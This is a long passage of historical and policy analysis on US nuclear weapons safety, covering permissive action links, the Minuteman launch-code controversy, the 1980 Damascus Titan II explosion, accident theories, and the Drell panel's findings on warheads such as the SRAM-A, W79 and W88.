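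The two-person rule guards against a single rogue insider. At least two qualified people, each able to recognise a wrong action by the other, must be present whenever anyone is near a nuclear weapon or its controls. In a Minuteman launch centre, the underground post from which two officers control ten missiles, the keyholes are too far apart for one person to turn both keys. Two officers acting together could still defeat this, so an immediate launch also requires a second centre to turn its keys. Elliott writes that without a second centre, the launch goes ahead only after a delay of several hours, during which other crews can cancel it.

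The delay allows a single centre that survives an attack to launch all fifty missiles in its squadron. But it also means that other crews must be awake and decide to act if one centre sends a launch command without authority. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2008) describes crew members napping with their alarm circuits switched off, and the colleague on watch sometimes falling asleep too.

### American weapons in allied hands

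The first permissive action links (PALs) were a response mainly to the risk of allies using American weapons without permission, rather than to fear of rogue American officers. By the late 1950s the United States had put nuclear weapons on aircraft and missiles operated by its NATO allies, although American law required it to keep custody of them. A congressional party that inspected the bases found fully operational weapons on allied aircraft, ready for take-off with foreign pilots in the cockpit. At a German airfield, the only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

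Agnew promoted a coded switch as a better answer. It is unclear who thought of it first. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* mentions evidence that Fred Iklé had the idea at the RAND research institute in 1957–58, though the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also claimed credit. When Agnew showed the committee an early version, the armed services opposed it. The Joint Chiefs argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness" and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough for their purpose. Jack Howard of Sandia recalled that when he gave his own demonstration, the military politely told him he had a solution without a problem. Sandia's engineers had called the device a "prescribed action link", but changed "prescribed" to "permissive" to make it sound less restrictive.

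President Kennedy stoped sending weapons to the allies until the question was settled. In June 1962 he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO. The American Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs during the Cuban missile crisis that October, so the Joint Chiefs, on Kennedy's orders, told the US commander there to destroy them rather than let anyone fire them without the president's permission. In March 1963 Kennedy gave the lock project the highest national priority.

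The Joint Chiefs' objection was partly right. A lock is one more part that must work, and the batteries in early PALs could run down without warning, leaving weapons that nobody could unlock. But the Joint Chiefs were judging weapons one at a time. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that commanders wanted nuclear weapons close to the West German frontier, where a Soviet advance might overrun them within hours. Locks made it acceptable to keep weapons there, because a captured weapon was useless without its code. Each weapon was slightly less ready, but the Army could keep more of them near the front, and this eventually won over much of the military.

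However, installation was slow. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey fought, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many American tactical weapons still had no PALs. Installing them took about two more years. As late as 1981, about half the American weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks.

### The Minuteman zeros

The 1962 directive did not cover the Strategic Air Command's missiles in the United States. The administration took up a "permissive link for Minuteman" separately in 1963, which led to a different kind of lock. According to Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied PALs, it controlled the missile and was not part of the warhead. It could prevent a launch, but it would not have protected a warhead removed from its missile.

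Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed that even this lock was left open. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he wrote that the command set the code to eight zeros because it worried more about the lock delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorised one. The launch checklist required crews to make sure that no digit other than zero had been dialled in. Robert McNamara, who believed he had personally ensured that the locks were installed, told Blair he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

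The House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force whether the Minuteman launch code had been eight zeros. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the Air Force's answer that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, meaning to unlock it so that it will accept a launch command. In passages quoted by the trivia site Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force added that enabling and launching are separate steps and that the control centres do not store the codes.

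Blair (2015) replied with extracts from the technical manuals. The 1973 manual instructed crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". This is weak evidence by itself, because the 1978 manual gives the same instruction with a different setting, and that setting is only where the switches rest until the crew enters a code. The checklists are better evidence. In the earlier checklist, the crew turns a switch to "enable", with no step for entering a code. The 1978 version adds that step.

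Both sides may be right about the digits. The earlier manual states that turning the switch made a "secure code" available for transmission to the missiles. If the equipment stored that code and released it when the dials stood at zero, the missiles may never have received eight zeros. The Strategic Air Command's history for 1977 is consistent with this. It describes removing the "launch enable code" from the launch centres but does not give the code.

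But where the code was kept matters more than its digits. The command's history confirms that until 1977 each launch centre had everything it needed to unlock its missiles, so the Air Force's statement that the centres do not store codes is true only of later years. Crews in the early 1970s could have unlocked their missiles without a code from higher command, as Blair had said. They still needed two people to turn the keys, and a second centre to avoid the delay, so one officer could not have launched a missile alone.

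Blair and Bellovin disagree about how surprising this was. Blair thought the zeros violated the spirit of Kennedy's directive. Bellovin replied that PALs were meant for weapons that might be captured, not for American launch crews, and that the Pentagon was always likely to worry more about a lock failing in wartime. But he agreed with Blair about the danger, since terrorists could have seized a launch centre. McNamara believed the locks were in use, and Blair writes that presidents apparently presumed so too. Blair (2014), reviewing Schlosser's book, describes such ignorance among top leaders as common.

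The Strategic Air Command accepted a real lock partly to save money. Blair had pressed for a change since leaving the Air Force in 1974 and co-wrote an article on the terrorist threat in 1977, the year the command fitted new panels. According to the command's history, however, it wanted to employ fewer crews, each working more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. This weakened the two-person rule, and to compensate the command made crews wait for an unlock code sent with the launch order. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty for years anyway.

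### If nobody is left to send the code

The command's underlying worry was reasonable. A coded lock makes a weapon depend on a message, and an attack might kill the people who can send it or cut their communications. An attack aimed at the leadership, which strategists call a decapitating strike, could leave crews with undamaged missiles they could not fire.

Elliott describes the choice this creates. If one headquarters holds all the codes, destroying it disables the whole arsenal. If many lower commands hold copies, a leak becomes more likely. Suppose that an attack destroys each site with probability one half and that each site has one chance in a thousand of leaking the code. These are invented values, but they show how the two risks move:

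| Sites holding the code | All sites destroyed | At least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

Extra copies look very worthwhile here, mainly because the table treats each site's survival as independent of the others'. One large attack would probably hit many sites at once, and so would a failure of their shared communications network.

Presidents also dealt with the problem by delegating launch authority in advance. In December 1959 Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. Kennedy left the arrangement in place, although McNamara argued against it, and Johnson renewed it in 1964. How far it extended in later decades remains classified.

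Commanders with delegated authority also needed access to the codes, because they couldn't use the weapons without unlocking them. The open literature suggests that the codes were fairly widely distributed, though not to the crews of individual weapons. The card a president carries proves to the military that an order comes from the president, but it does not unlock any weapon.

A PAL therefore guarantees only that whoever fires a weapon has the code. Once commanders have the code, the lock can't control what they do with the weapon, which is one reason War on the Rocks warns that the risk of unauthorised launches would rise after a first limited strike. A lock doesn't restrain the president either. Blair, in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, supports keeping the decision out of military hands, but argues that the same system leaves presidents free to start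 a nuclear war without apparent cause and puts them under heavy pressure to retaliate in haste.

### Britain relies on its officers

Britain fitted no PALs to its own weapons. The BBC reported in 2007 that Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser on defence, had recommended them to the defence secretary in 1966. The Royal Navy objected that it would be insulting to suggest that senior officers might disobey clear orders. Until the Royal Air Force retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998, ground crews armed them with a key like that of a bicycle lock and needed no code.

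The crew of a British missile submarine can launch its missiles without a code from land, though several people must act together. Each submarine has a safe containing a handwritten letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government.

Doing without codes makes more sense for Britain than it would for the United States. The Americans introduced locks because of allied pilots, and Britain had no equivalent because its forces kept their own weapons. Britain also usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, and its government sits in a city that a few warheads could destroy. If London held the only code, a single attack could disable the entire deterrent.

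The contrast with American practice is also smaller than it looks. American missile submarines had no coded locks until the late 1990s for a similar reason. Radio messages reach a submerged boat slowly and unreliably, so the submarines relied instead on procedures that involved most of the crew.

Both navies relied on discipline, which is hard for outsiders to check. The Minuteman crews slept on duty for years in breach of the two-person rule, and according to Blair, the Air Force ignored it.

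## Damascus, 1980: the missile as a hazard to its own warhead

Missiles let the Air Force give up airborne alert, but they put each warhead on top of tons of propellant. Three of the 32 accidents on the Department of Defense list happened to missiles at their launch sites. In June 1960 a helium tank exploded inside a BOMARC, an air defence missile in New Jersey that crews kept ready to launch in two minutes. The fire destroyed the warhead, and water from the hoses spread contamination about 100 feet. In December 1964 two airmen were repairing the security system of a Minuteman silo in South Dakota when a small rocket below the warhead fired. The warhead fell about 75 feet to the bottom of the silo, and the impact tore out its batteries. The third accident, near Damascus, Arkansas, destroyed a Titan II and its silo and killed an airman.

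### A missile that stayed fuelled

Titan II was the largest intercontinental missile the United States ever built. Its predecessor, Titan I, burned liquid oxygen, which cannot be stored for long, so crews had to fill the missile and raise it out of its silo before launch. Titan II used two liquids that ignite on contact, a fuel called Aerozine-50 and an oxidiser, nitrogen tetroxide. Both could stay in its tanks, so the missile could launch from inside its silo within a minute.

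The same chemistry made the missile dangerous to keep. In the opening chapter of *Command and Control*, reprinted in WTTW's *Seek and Destroy* (2014), Eric Schlosser explains that the fuel can also catch fire on contact with wool, rags or rust. Its vapour can explode at a concentration of only 2%. The oxidiser boils at 70°F, ten degrees above the temperature of the silo, and its vapour destroys lung tissue. In each of the missile's two stages, the oxidiser tank sat directly above the fuel tank. The first stage held about 85,000 pounds of fuel and 163,000 pounds of oxidiser, and the second about a quarter as much. The W53 warhead, with a yield of nine megatons, sat on top.

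The Air Force had 54 of these missiles in Arkansas, Arizona and Kansas. They made up only one in twenty of its land-based missiles but carried roughly a third of their total explosive power, which helps explain why the Air Force kept them so long.

The worst Titan II accidents before 1980 did not involve a warhead's explosives. In August 1965, a fire during an upgrade of a silo near Searcy, Arkansas, killed 53 workers. *Countdown to Disaster*, a University of Arkansas at Little Rock exhibition, calls it the deadliest accident at any US nuclear weapons facility. The missile was unarmed and did not burn, and the Air Force later moved it to a complex near Damascus.

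An eight-man team was loading oxidiser at Rock, Kansas, in August 1978 when some escaped, killing two airmen and injuring about thirty. According to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, Staff Sergeant Thomas saw two colleagues sprayed and jumped down to the missile to stop the leak. The pressurised gas then breached his suit.

Smaller leaks were common, partly because the missiles' seals were corroding with age. According to *The Broken Arrow Project*, the Air Force disclosed 125 accidents at Titan sites between 1975 and 1979, or about one every two weeks. One of them, in January 1978 at Launch Complex 374-7, the site that exploded two years later, sent a cloud of oxidiser vapour 3,000 feet long across a highway.

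### The night of 18 September

On 18 September 1980 a warning light at Complex 374-7 signalled low pressure in the second stage's oxidiser tank. The usual remedy was to add nitrogen. At about 6:30 p.m. David Powell, who was 21 and had almost three years' experience, walked onto a steel platform beside the missile with Jeffrey Plumb, a 19-year-old trainee who was not qualified for the work. Both wore airtight suits with about an hour's supply of air.

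Their checklist required them to remove a pressure cap without exceeding 160 foot-pounds of torque, since more could damage the missile's skin. The Air Force had recently begun requiring a torque wrench for the job. Knight (2020), in *AMC Heritage*, writes that the men had left the wrench in the truck, several flights of stairs up, and used a ratchet instead. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015), someone had been using the ratchet as a doorstop.

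The socket, which weighed eight or nine pounds, came off the ratchet and slipped through the narrow gap between the platform and the missile. It fell at least 70 feet, hit the steel ring supporting the missile at about 45 miles an hour, bounced, and punched a hole in the first stage's fuel tank.

According to Fourmilab's review of Schlosser's book, alarms in the control centre indicated leaks of both fuel and oxidiser, which could not be right because the two would already have met and exploded. The crew had no checklist for a large fuel leak inside the silo.

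Fuel was draining from the bottom of the tank, and no air could get in at the top to replace it. Once the pressure inside fell below the pressure outside, the atmosphere would start to crush the tank. About 225,000 pounds of propellant sat above it, in the first stage's oxidiser tank and the second stage. If the tank buckled, the missile would collapse, and the oxidiser would fall into a silo full of fuel.

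The commander of the missile wing at Little Rock set up a hazard team, and by 9 p.m. everyone had left the complex. This protected the crew but left nobody inside to watch the instruments or open the doors. About an hour later security police began moving local residents, eventually about 1,400. The wing now conferred on decisions with the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and Martin Marietta, which had built the missile. They had to choose between leaving the tank to fail and sending men into vapour that a spark could ignite.

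The fence and doors that kept intruders away from the warhead also delayed the people trying to save it. Greg Devlin and Rex Hukle, the first men sent in, had to cut through the security fence and force a steel door with a crowbar. In a comment on the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*, Devlin recalls trying to pump open a 6,000-pound blast door until their air ran low.

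David Livingston and Jeff Kennedy went next and measured fuel vapour at the top of their instruments' range. Accounts of the next few minutes differ. Knight writes that they were ordered to go back and switch on an exhaust fan, and that the missile exploded soon afterwards. According to the encyclopedia, they were on the surface, sitting on the edge of the entrance and waiting for instructions. Both accounts could be right if one of the men had already been back down to the fan.

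A spark from the fan is a plausible cause, but according to Fourmilab the missile collapsed. The Defense Department says only that fuel vapour ignited about eight and a half hours after the puncture.

The explosion, at about 3 a.m., threw the silo's 740-ton door 200 feet into the air, and it landed some 600 feet away. Kennedy landed 150 feet from the silo with a broken leg. Livingston lay in the rubble for some time before rescuers found him, and he died that day. Twenty-one others were injured.

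### The state of the warhead

The warhead landed about 100 feet from the complex's entry gate, but local officials were not told. NZPA-AP's *N-warhead blown clear* (1980) quotes a county sheriff who learned from military radio traffic that rescue workers had searched the pastures for the warhead, and that it was still there on Saturday night, a day and a half after the explosion. As at Palomares, official policy was to neither confirm nor deny that a nuclear weapon was involved. A congressional inquiry later recommended changing that policy.

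The Defense Department reported that it had recovered the warhead intact and found no radioactive contamination. Newspapers described the warhead as damaged when a truck took it away, so "intact" probably meant in one piece.

Knight credits a safety feature with preventing a detonation. The feature probably did keep the firing circuit from setting off the warhead, because a single violent throw does not reproduce the forces of a flight. The Department gave a similar explanation for the 1964 fall in South Dakota. But the W53 was designed before strong links existed, so stray current in its wiring posed the same kind of danger as in the bombs at Goldsboro.

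No safety feature explains why the conventional explosive did not detonate. It was the same sensitive type that had detonated in six bombs at Palomares and Thule. The blast may have helped by throwing the warhead clear of the burning silo. Schlosser adds that the core was highly enriched uranium, with no plutonium, so a detonation of the explosive would have caused much less contamination than at Palomares.

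### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Knight, writing for an Air Force magazine, concludes that airmen should use the tools their orders require. This is good advice, but better discipline will not fully solve the problem of a missile that one dropped socket can destroy.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a general theory of this point in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that combine two properties:

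- **Interactive complexity:** parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time.
- **Tight coupling:** one step leads directly to the next, with little slack and few other ways to reach a safe state.

A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. Nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called their accidents "normal" because they arise from the system's structure, although they may be rare. He reserved the term for accidents in which several failures interact unexpectedly. He called an accident a component failure accident if one part breaks and the consequences are easy to foresee.

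Damascus is strong evidence that a system can be tightly coupled even when an accident takes hours to unfold. The Air Force had more than eight hours, but it had no way to make the missile safe because nobody could plug the hole, refill the tank or remove the oxidiser above it.

The evidence on complexity is more mixed. A heavy object falling past a thin-walled fuel tank is an obvious hazard, so the accident began much like a component failure. The later hours fit Perrow's theory better, because the safeguards interfered with one another. Evacuating the crew left the rescuers locked out, their protective suits limited how long they could work on the doors, and the fan meant to clear the vapour may have ignited it.

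Perrow also thought such systems make contradictory demands on their operators. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, but complexity requires people on the spot to improvise. The Strategic Air Command chose central control. Kennedy received a reprimand for an earlier trip into the complex against orders and then, in May 1981, a medal for heroism that night.

### The high-reliability reply

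In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, started from a different observation, that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. The group studied air traffic control, an electricity company and Navy aircraft carriers, where even a junior sailor can stop flight operations.

*The Arrogance of Optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1995) describes a case similar to the Damascus accident. A sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Commanders diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool, and they commended the sailor the next day.

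In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan compared the two schools' expectations with the record of American nuclear forces. He looked mainly at the Cuban missile crisis, the Thule crash and false warnings of Soviet attack. He considered these forces a hard test for Perrow's theory, since they had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. The table applies the same comparison to Damascus.

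| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory | Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders can put safety first | Safety competes with other goals | Missiles stayed fuelled despite frequent leaks |
| Backups | Make up for unreliable parts | Add complexity and can fail together | Each entry team faced the same locked doors |
| Authority | Trained people on the spot can act | No structure suits both coupling and complexity | Distant headquarters made the decisions |
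| Learning | Organisations learn from errors and drills | Blame and secrecy distort the lessons | No checklist for a large fuel leak after 18 years |

Sagan found many more dangerous incidents than the public record suggested, and found that commands were slow to learn from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory was the better guide. He put more weight than Perrow had on politics inside organisations, where commands protect their own reputations. The Strategic Air Command, for example, left Goldsboro out of its own history.

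La Porte answered that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley group had described what unusually reliable organisations do and had never claimed that these practices would prevent every accident. On this view, Damascus is weak evidence against the theory, because a trainee, a missing tool and a missing checklist are signs of an organisation that did not meet the theory's conditions. The warhead also survived the explosion of a fully loaded missile without a nuclear yield or a leak, so the most important layer of protection worked.

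The first part of this reply is weaker than it looks, because if any serious accident proves that an organisation was not highly reliable, no accident can count against the theory. A fair test has to be based on how the organisation looked before an accident, and in early September 1980 the Strategic Air Command would have scored well on discipline, training and checklists, though badly on letting junior people act. The second part rests on one warhead, whose explosive had no special protection against shock. Perrow's theory has a similar weakness, since it gives no accident rate and so can't be refuted by a long period without accidents.

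The theories differ most in what they recommend. High-reliability theorists would improve the training, procedures and authority of the people around the missile. Perrow thought it better to give up a technology if it could do catastrophic harm and could be replaced. The first inquiries after Damascus found no need for that. An official panel found Titan II "safe and supportable", according to a summary in Aviation Week (1981), and the congressional inquiry considered it essentially reliable. But the Air Force filled in the destroyed complex rather than spend about $225 million to replace it. In October 1981 the Reagan administration decided to retire the whole force, and the last Titan II left service in 1987.

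The remaining American land-based missiles burned solid propellant, which cannot leak but can still burn or explode. By 1990 reviewers were worried about this danger in the Trident II, which carries its warheads around a rocket motor. Bombers on the ground also remained a risk. Three days before the socket fell, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons had burned at Grand Forks, North Dakota.

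## Known flaws left in service: from the 1974 warning to the Drell panel

On 15 September 1980, an engine caught fire during a practice start on a B-52 that was on ground alert at Grand Forks, loaded with hydrogen bombs and nuclear-armed missiles. According to Schlosser's *Command and Control*, the fire burned for about three hours while a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the fuselage and the weapons. It ended after Tim Griffis, a civilian fire inspector, climbed into the aircraft and cut off the fuel.

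The missiles were SRAM-As, short-range attack missiles for bombers. Their W69 warhead had entered service in 1972 with conventional high explosive and no strong links. Sandia had formally warned about weapons of this kind almost six years before the fire, and the SRAM-A stayed on alert for almost ten years after it.

Roger Batzel of the Livermore laboratory told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that the accident could have been worse than Chernobyl if the wind had blown the other way. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a review for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs, estimated that such claims from laboratory officials were at least a hundred times too high. The 1990 panel's estimate of 100 square kilometres contaminated per detonated warhead supports Mello's view of the scale. Even so, several warheads detonating near a town would have been a far worse accident than any on American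 soil.

### The Fowler letter

By 1974 Bob Peurifoy, who had found the case for reform too weak in 1965, ran weapon development at Sandia and had the results of Stan Spray's tests. He drafted a letter that Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, sent on 15 November 1974 to Major General Ernest Graves, who oversaw weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission.

Fowler pointed out that designers had expected most bombs to stay in storage bunkers except for short trips. Many were instead sitting on fuelled aircraft, where a crash or fire was much more likely. Sandia could not predict how the bombs' circuits would behave in such an accident. Fowler asked the government to refit these weapons with modern safety devices or retire them.

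Sandia's engineers made the same case in person, showing officials the charred parts from Spray's tests in what became known as the "burned board" briefings. The parts did not show how likely a nuclear detonation was, so an official who preferred to wait could reply that no accident had ever caused one.

In the late 1970s, joint groups from the Defense Department and the commission's successor agreed with Sandia. They found that most weapon types then in the stockpile would behave unpredictably in an accident, according to *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), an annual report to the president from the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy. The first modifications did not begin until 1984.

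### Who could say yes

The Energy Department, which took over the weapons programme in 1977, designed and built the warheads. The Defense Department decided which weapons it needed and ran the nuclear alert. The two departments shared responsibility for safety, so neither could fix a weapon without the other's cooperation. Pentagon policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which let the services put their own requirements ahead of safety.

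Refits also competed for money with new weapons. The 1990 panel's full report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990), explains that improvements to old weapons were funded from a limited budget that gave priority to producing new ones. A refit therefore looked wasteful whenever a replacement was expected, but replacements were late or never arrived. In 1989 the departments planned to replace the last SRAM-As in 1998, 24 years after Fowler's letter, but the government cancelled the replacement missile in 1991.

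Restrictive procedures were meant to make up for weak designs in the meantime. They could keep a bomb away from hazards in storage, but they offered much less protection in the conditions that had worried Fowler, on an alert bomber that had to stand ready with full tanks and start its engines quickly.

The committees that reviewed weapon safety were poorly placed to object. Each service chaired the group that judged its own weapons, and most members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. When the government set up a new safety committee in 1989, it was chaired by a one-star admiral, though some members had two stars. The Drell panel called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest. The Energy Department should have balanced the services' influence, but for more than three years before October 1990 its top weapons post was either vacant or held by acting officials.

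Studies took up much of the time. In 1985 a group under Judge William Clark reported to the president that technical means of making the stockpile safer had existed since 1973, and found it "distressing" that modifications had not started until 1984. Energy Department staff ranked the whole stockpile by safety concern in 1987, and Gordon Moe led another review in 1988. None of these studies overturned Sandia's basic finding, and the weapons stayed in service during the reviews. It is hard to prove that anyone commissioned the studies in order to delay.

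The Energy Department refitted the B53 bomb quickly once the military wanted it. The Air Force moved this large, old bomb to the inactive reserve in 1984, then decided in 1987 that it needed some on alert again. The department began a crash programme that February to fit the bombs with a single strong link, and finished by October 1988. The work took only 20 months, but it fell short of the full 1968 standard.

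### The four weapons at the top of the list

The first four entries in the Energy Department's 1987 ranking were all bomber weapons.

| Weapon | What the departments did | Status at the end of 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| B28FI bomb | Refitted the alert bombs with better protection against accidental detonation, short of the modern standard | Unmodified bombs off alert |
| B53 bomb | Added one strong link | Refitted bombs on alert |
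| W69 warhead (SRAM-A) | Started work on a replacement missile and warhead | Unmodified, on alert |
| B61-1 bomb | Began converting it to the B61-7, with modern circuits and insensitive explosive | Unmodified bombs off alert |

The SRAM-A was by then the only weapon on bomber alert whose detonation safety had not been improved. The departments called this a matter "of great interest and concern", but they kept the missile on alert and reported no significant disagreement about safety. They had moved the final deliveries of its replacement up from 1999 to 1998.

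Engineers could have fixed the old missile by fitting it with the new W89 warhead, but the Air Force would have had to modify both the missile and the aircraft to send the unique signals that open strong links. Kidder thought refitting the W69 could solve the problem without a nuclear test. He also pointed out that leaving the missiles off the alert aircraft would be much simpler.

Moe's July 1988 review was blunter than the departments' own report. His group wrote that "attention to safety has waned" and that the potential for an accident would stay "unacceptably high" until the known problems were solved. It wanted the Energy Department to chair the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior body linking the two departments, whenever the council discussed safety. The Defense Department held two of the council's three seats. The government created a weapons safety committee under the council and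 began a safety study of the SRAM-A, but the missile stayed on alert.

Publicity finally got the SRAM-A removed from alert bombers. On 23 May 1990 the Washington Post reported safety problems in several warheads, and the directors of all three weapons laboratories told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the missile should come off alert. John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, told reporters that the odds of an accident were much less than one in 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited*. Nuckolls was speaking of accidents in general, but his figure is unlikely to have reassured many people, since the limit for a nuclear detonation was one in a million per accident.

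Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert on 8 June, 16 days after the hearing and more than 15 years after Fowler's letter. The relevant technical facts had not changed in those 16 days, but if the missile had stayed on alert, officials would now have had to explain why in public.

### What the Drell panel found

The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile appointed its own panel, chaired by Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had long advised the government. The other members were John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and Charles Townes, a physicist at Berkeley. The panel reported in December 1990.

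At the start of that year, 52% of American nuclear weapons had Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), the system of strong and weak links. The other 48% did not meet the standard for accidental detonation that the government had set 22 years earlier. Only 25% had insensitive high explosive, up from 21% in 1987 and 24% in 1988, although the Senate Armed Services Committee had strongly recommended in 1978 that all future weapons use it.

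The panel could also draw on three-dimensional simulations, which had only recently become practical. Older, two-dimensional models generally treated an explosion as symmetrical around an axis, but a bullet, fragment or hard corner can strike a weapon at any point. Drell and colleagues wrote that the older models had been inadequate and in some cases misleading, and that some warheads carried a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation than previously believed. Their unclassified report does not name those warheads.

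The panel praised the care with which the services handled nuclear weapons, and noted that no accident since 1968 had spread plutonium. Its main complaint was about how officials reached decisions. In any dispute, it wrote, they should require proof that a weapon was safe, rather than accept a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. It proposed "Red Teams" of experts who had no part in a weapon's design and would look for dangers that the designers had missed. These teams could take unresolved disputes straight to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. A separate advisory committee, also reporting to the secretaries, would check that nobody buried a serious problem.

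The panel wanted ENDS in every weapon, and both insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits in every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft. A fire-resistant pit encases the plutonium in a metal shell that can contain it, even when molten, through several hours of burning jet fuel at about 1,000°C. It offers little protection if the explosive detonates, or in a missile propellant fire, which burns hotter. The panel saw no technical reason to delay any of this. It also warned that taking the SRAM-A off alert while keeping it in reserve was not enough, because crews would load it back onto bombers in a crisis, when an accident would be most dangerous.

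### The W79 artillery shell

The W79, a modern eight-inch nuclear artillery shell, had ENDS, but in early 1988 three-dimensional calculations cast doubt on whether it was one-point safe. The Los Angeles Times reported that the shell could burst open if something hit it hard in a sensitive spot.

Von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, a commentary on the debate that followed, explains why shells were especially vulnerable. A shell has to fit down a gun barrel, which leaves little room for an effective implosion. Its core therefore has to be closer to a chain reaction before compression, so an accidental detonation could start one with less compression. The lack of space also ruled out insensitive explosive.

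The departments modified the W79 quickly, and the panel cited the artillery shells as an example of how to handle a safety problem. Public accounts do not describe the modification in detail. Von Hippel suggests that such a shell could be made safe with neutron-absorbing wire inside the hollow core, withdrawn shortly before the shell reaches its target. The device that had stuck in the W47 worked on the same principle. Engineers were also redesigning the W82, a smaller shell still in development, to make it one-point safe.

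The W79 had been in service for only eight years and stood mostly in Europe, where a plutonium leak would have caused a political crisis. Its refit probably also had little effect on the performance available to the Army. The SRAM-A was part of the bomber alert, and removing it visibly reduced readiness. These differences may explain why the W79 problem took two years to fix and the SRAM-A problem took more than 15, although the evidence is too thin to be certain.

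### The W88 and the motor in the middle

The hardest case in the panel's report was a new missile, the Trident II (D5), which entered service in 1990 with the W88 warhead. To fit three rocket stages into a submarine's launch tube, designers had mounted the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor rather than on top of it. The warheads contained conventional explosive, and the motor's high-energy propellant could detonate.

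The table gives the panel's figures for how easily each of the materials detonates.

| | Conventional explosive | Insensitive explosive | High-energy propellant | Composite propellant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest charge that sets it off (ounces) | about 0.001 | over 4 | about 0.001 | over 350 |
| Diameter below which a detonation dies out (inches) | about 0.1 | 0.5 | about 0.1 | over 40 |
| Shock pressure needed (kilobars) | 20 | 90 | 30 | none established |
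| Impact speed needed (mph) | 100 | 1,200–1,300 | not given | not given |

The high-energy propellant in the motor was almost as easy to detonate as the conventional explosive in the warheads around it. Composite propellant and insensitive explosive would both have been much harder to detonate in an accident.

The panel worried that a missile could fall during loading. If the fall detonated the motor, fragments could strike the sides of the warheads and set off their explosive at several points at once. This could disperse plutonium or possibly produce a nuclear yield above the four-pound limit. The risk depends on how likely the fall is to detonate the motor and how likely the motor is then to detonate a warhead. The panel thought that the data needed for a credible estimate of how well the missile met modern standards did not yet exist.

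The Navy had chosen conventional explosive in 1983 because it wanted the missile to reach its maximum range with all eight warheads aboard. A warhead needs about half as much again, by weight, of the weaker insensitive explosive. For the W88, the panel gave three ways of paying for this:

- keep eight warheads and the full range, but reduce the yield of each by a modest amount;
- keep eight warheads and the full yield, but lose perhaps 10% of the range;
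- keep the range and yield, but carry seven warheads.

With seven warheads per missile, a submarine with 24 missiles would have carried 168 warheads instead of 192. The area of sea from which a submarine can reach a given target grows roughly with the square of the missile's range, so cutting the range by 10% would have shrunk that area by almost a fifth (0.9² = 0.81), making it easier for an enemy to search. Changing the third-stage propellant would have reduced the range by only 100 to 150 nautical miles, less than 4%.

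These losses are real, but the force was designed to fight a very large war. The panel expected arms control treaties to reduce the number of warheads on each missile anyway. It pointed out that with fewer warheads, a Trident with insensitive explosive, composite propellant and fire-resistant pits could fly farther than the existing missile with eight. Production of the W88 had also stopped because the plant that made its pits had shut down. The panel therefore asked the government to decide whether to use the pause for a redesign, but did not recommend either choice.

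### Kidder's answer and the Navy's case

Kidder gave Congress his own assessment in September 1990 and updated it in December 1991. He agreed that the stockpile needed improvement and that older weapons should get modern electrical safety features. But he thought the quickest gains would come from changing where weapons went, not how they were built. He considered aircraft the greatest danger, so he wanted the military to stop flying nuclear weapons in peacetime and to keep armed bombers away from active runways.

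In 1988 the military flew about 1,000 weapons containing conventional explosive within the continental United States, although the Energy Department had calculated that a road accident was about a hundred times less likely than an air crash to disperse plutonium. Moving these weapons by land would have reduced the risk without requiring new warheads.

Kidder accepted that insensitive explosive would make the W88 safer, but wrote that the safety tests so far suggested it was not needed to meet the existing requirements. Submarine warheads were kept in more protected conditions than bombs, and he knew of no accident in which a submarine warhead had scattered plutonium. He thought the Navy should take stricter precautions when handling and loading the warheads in return for the exemption.

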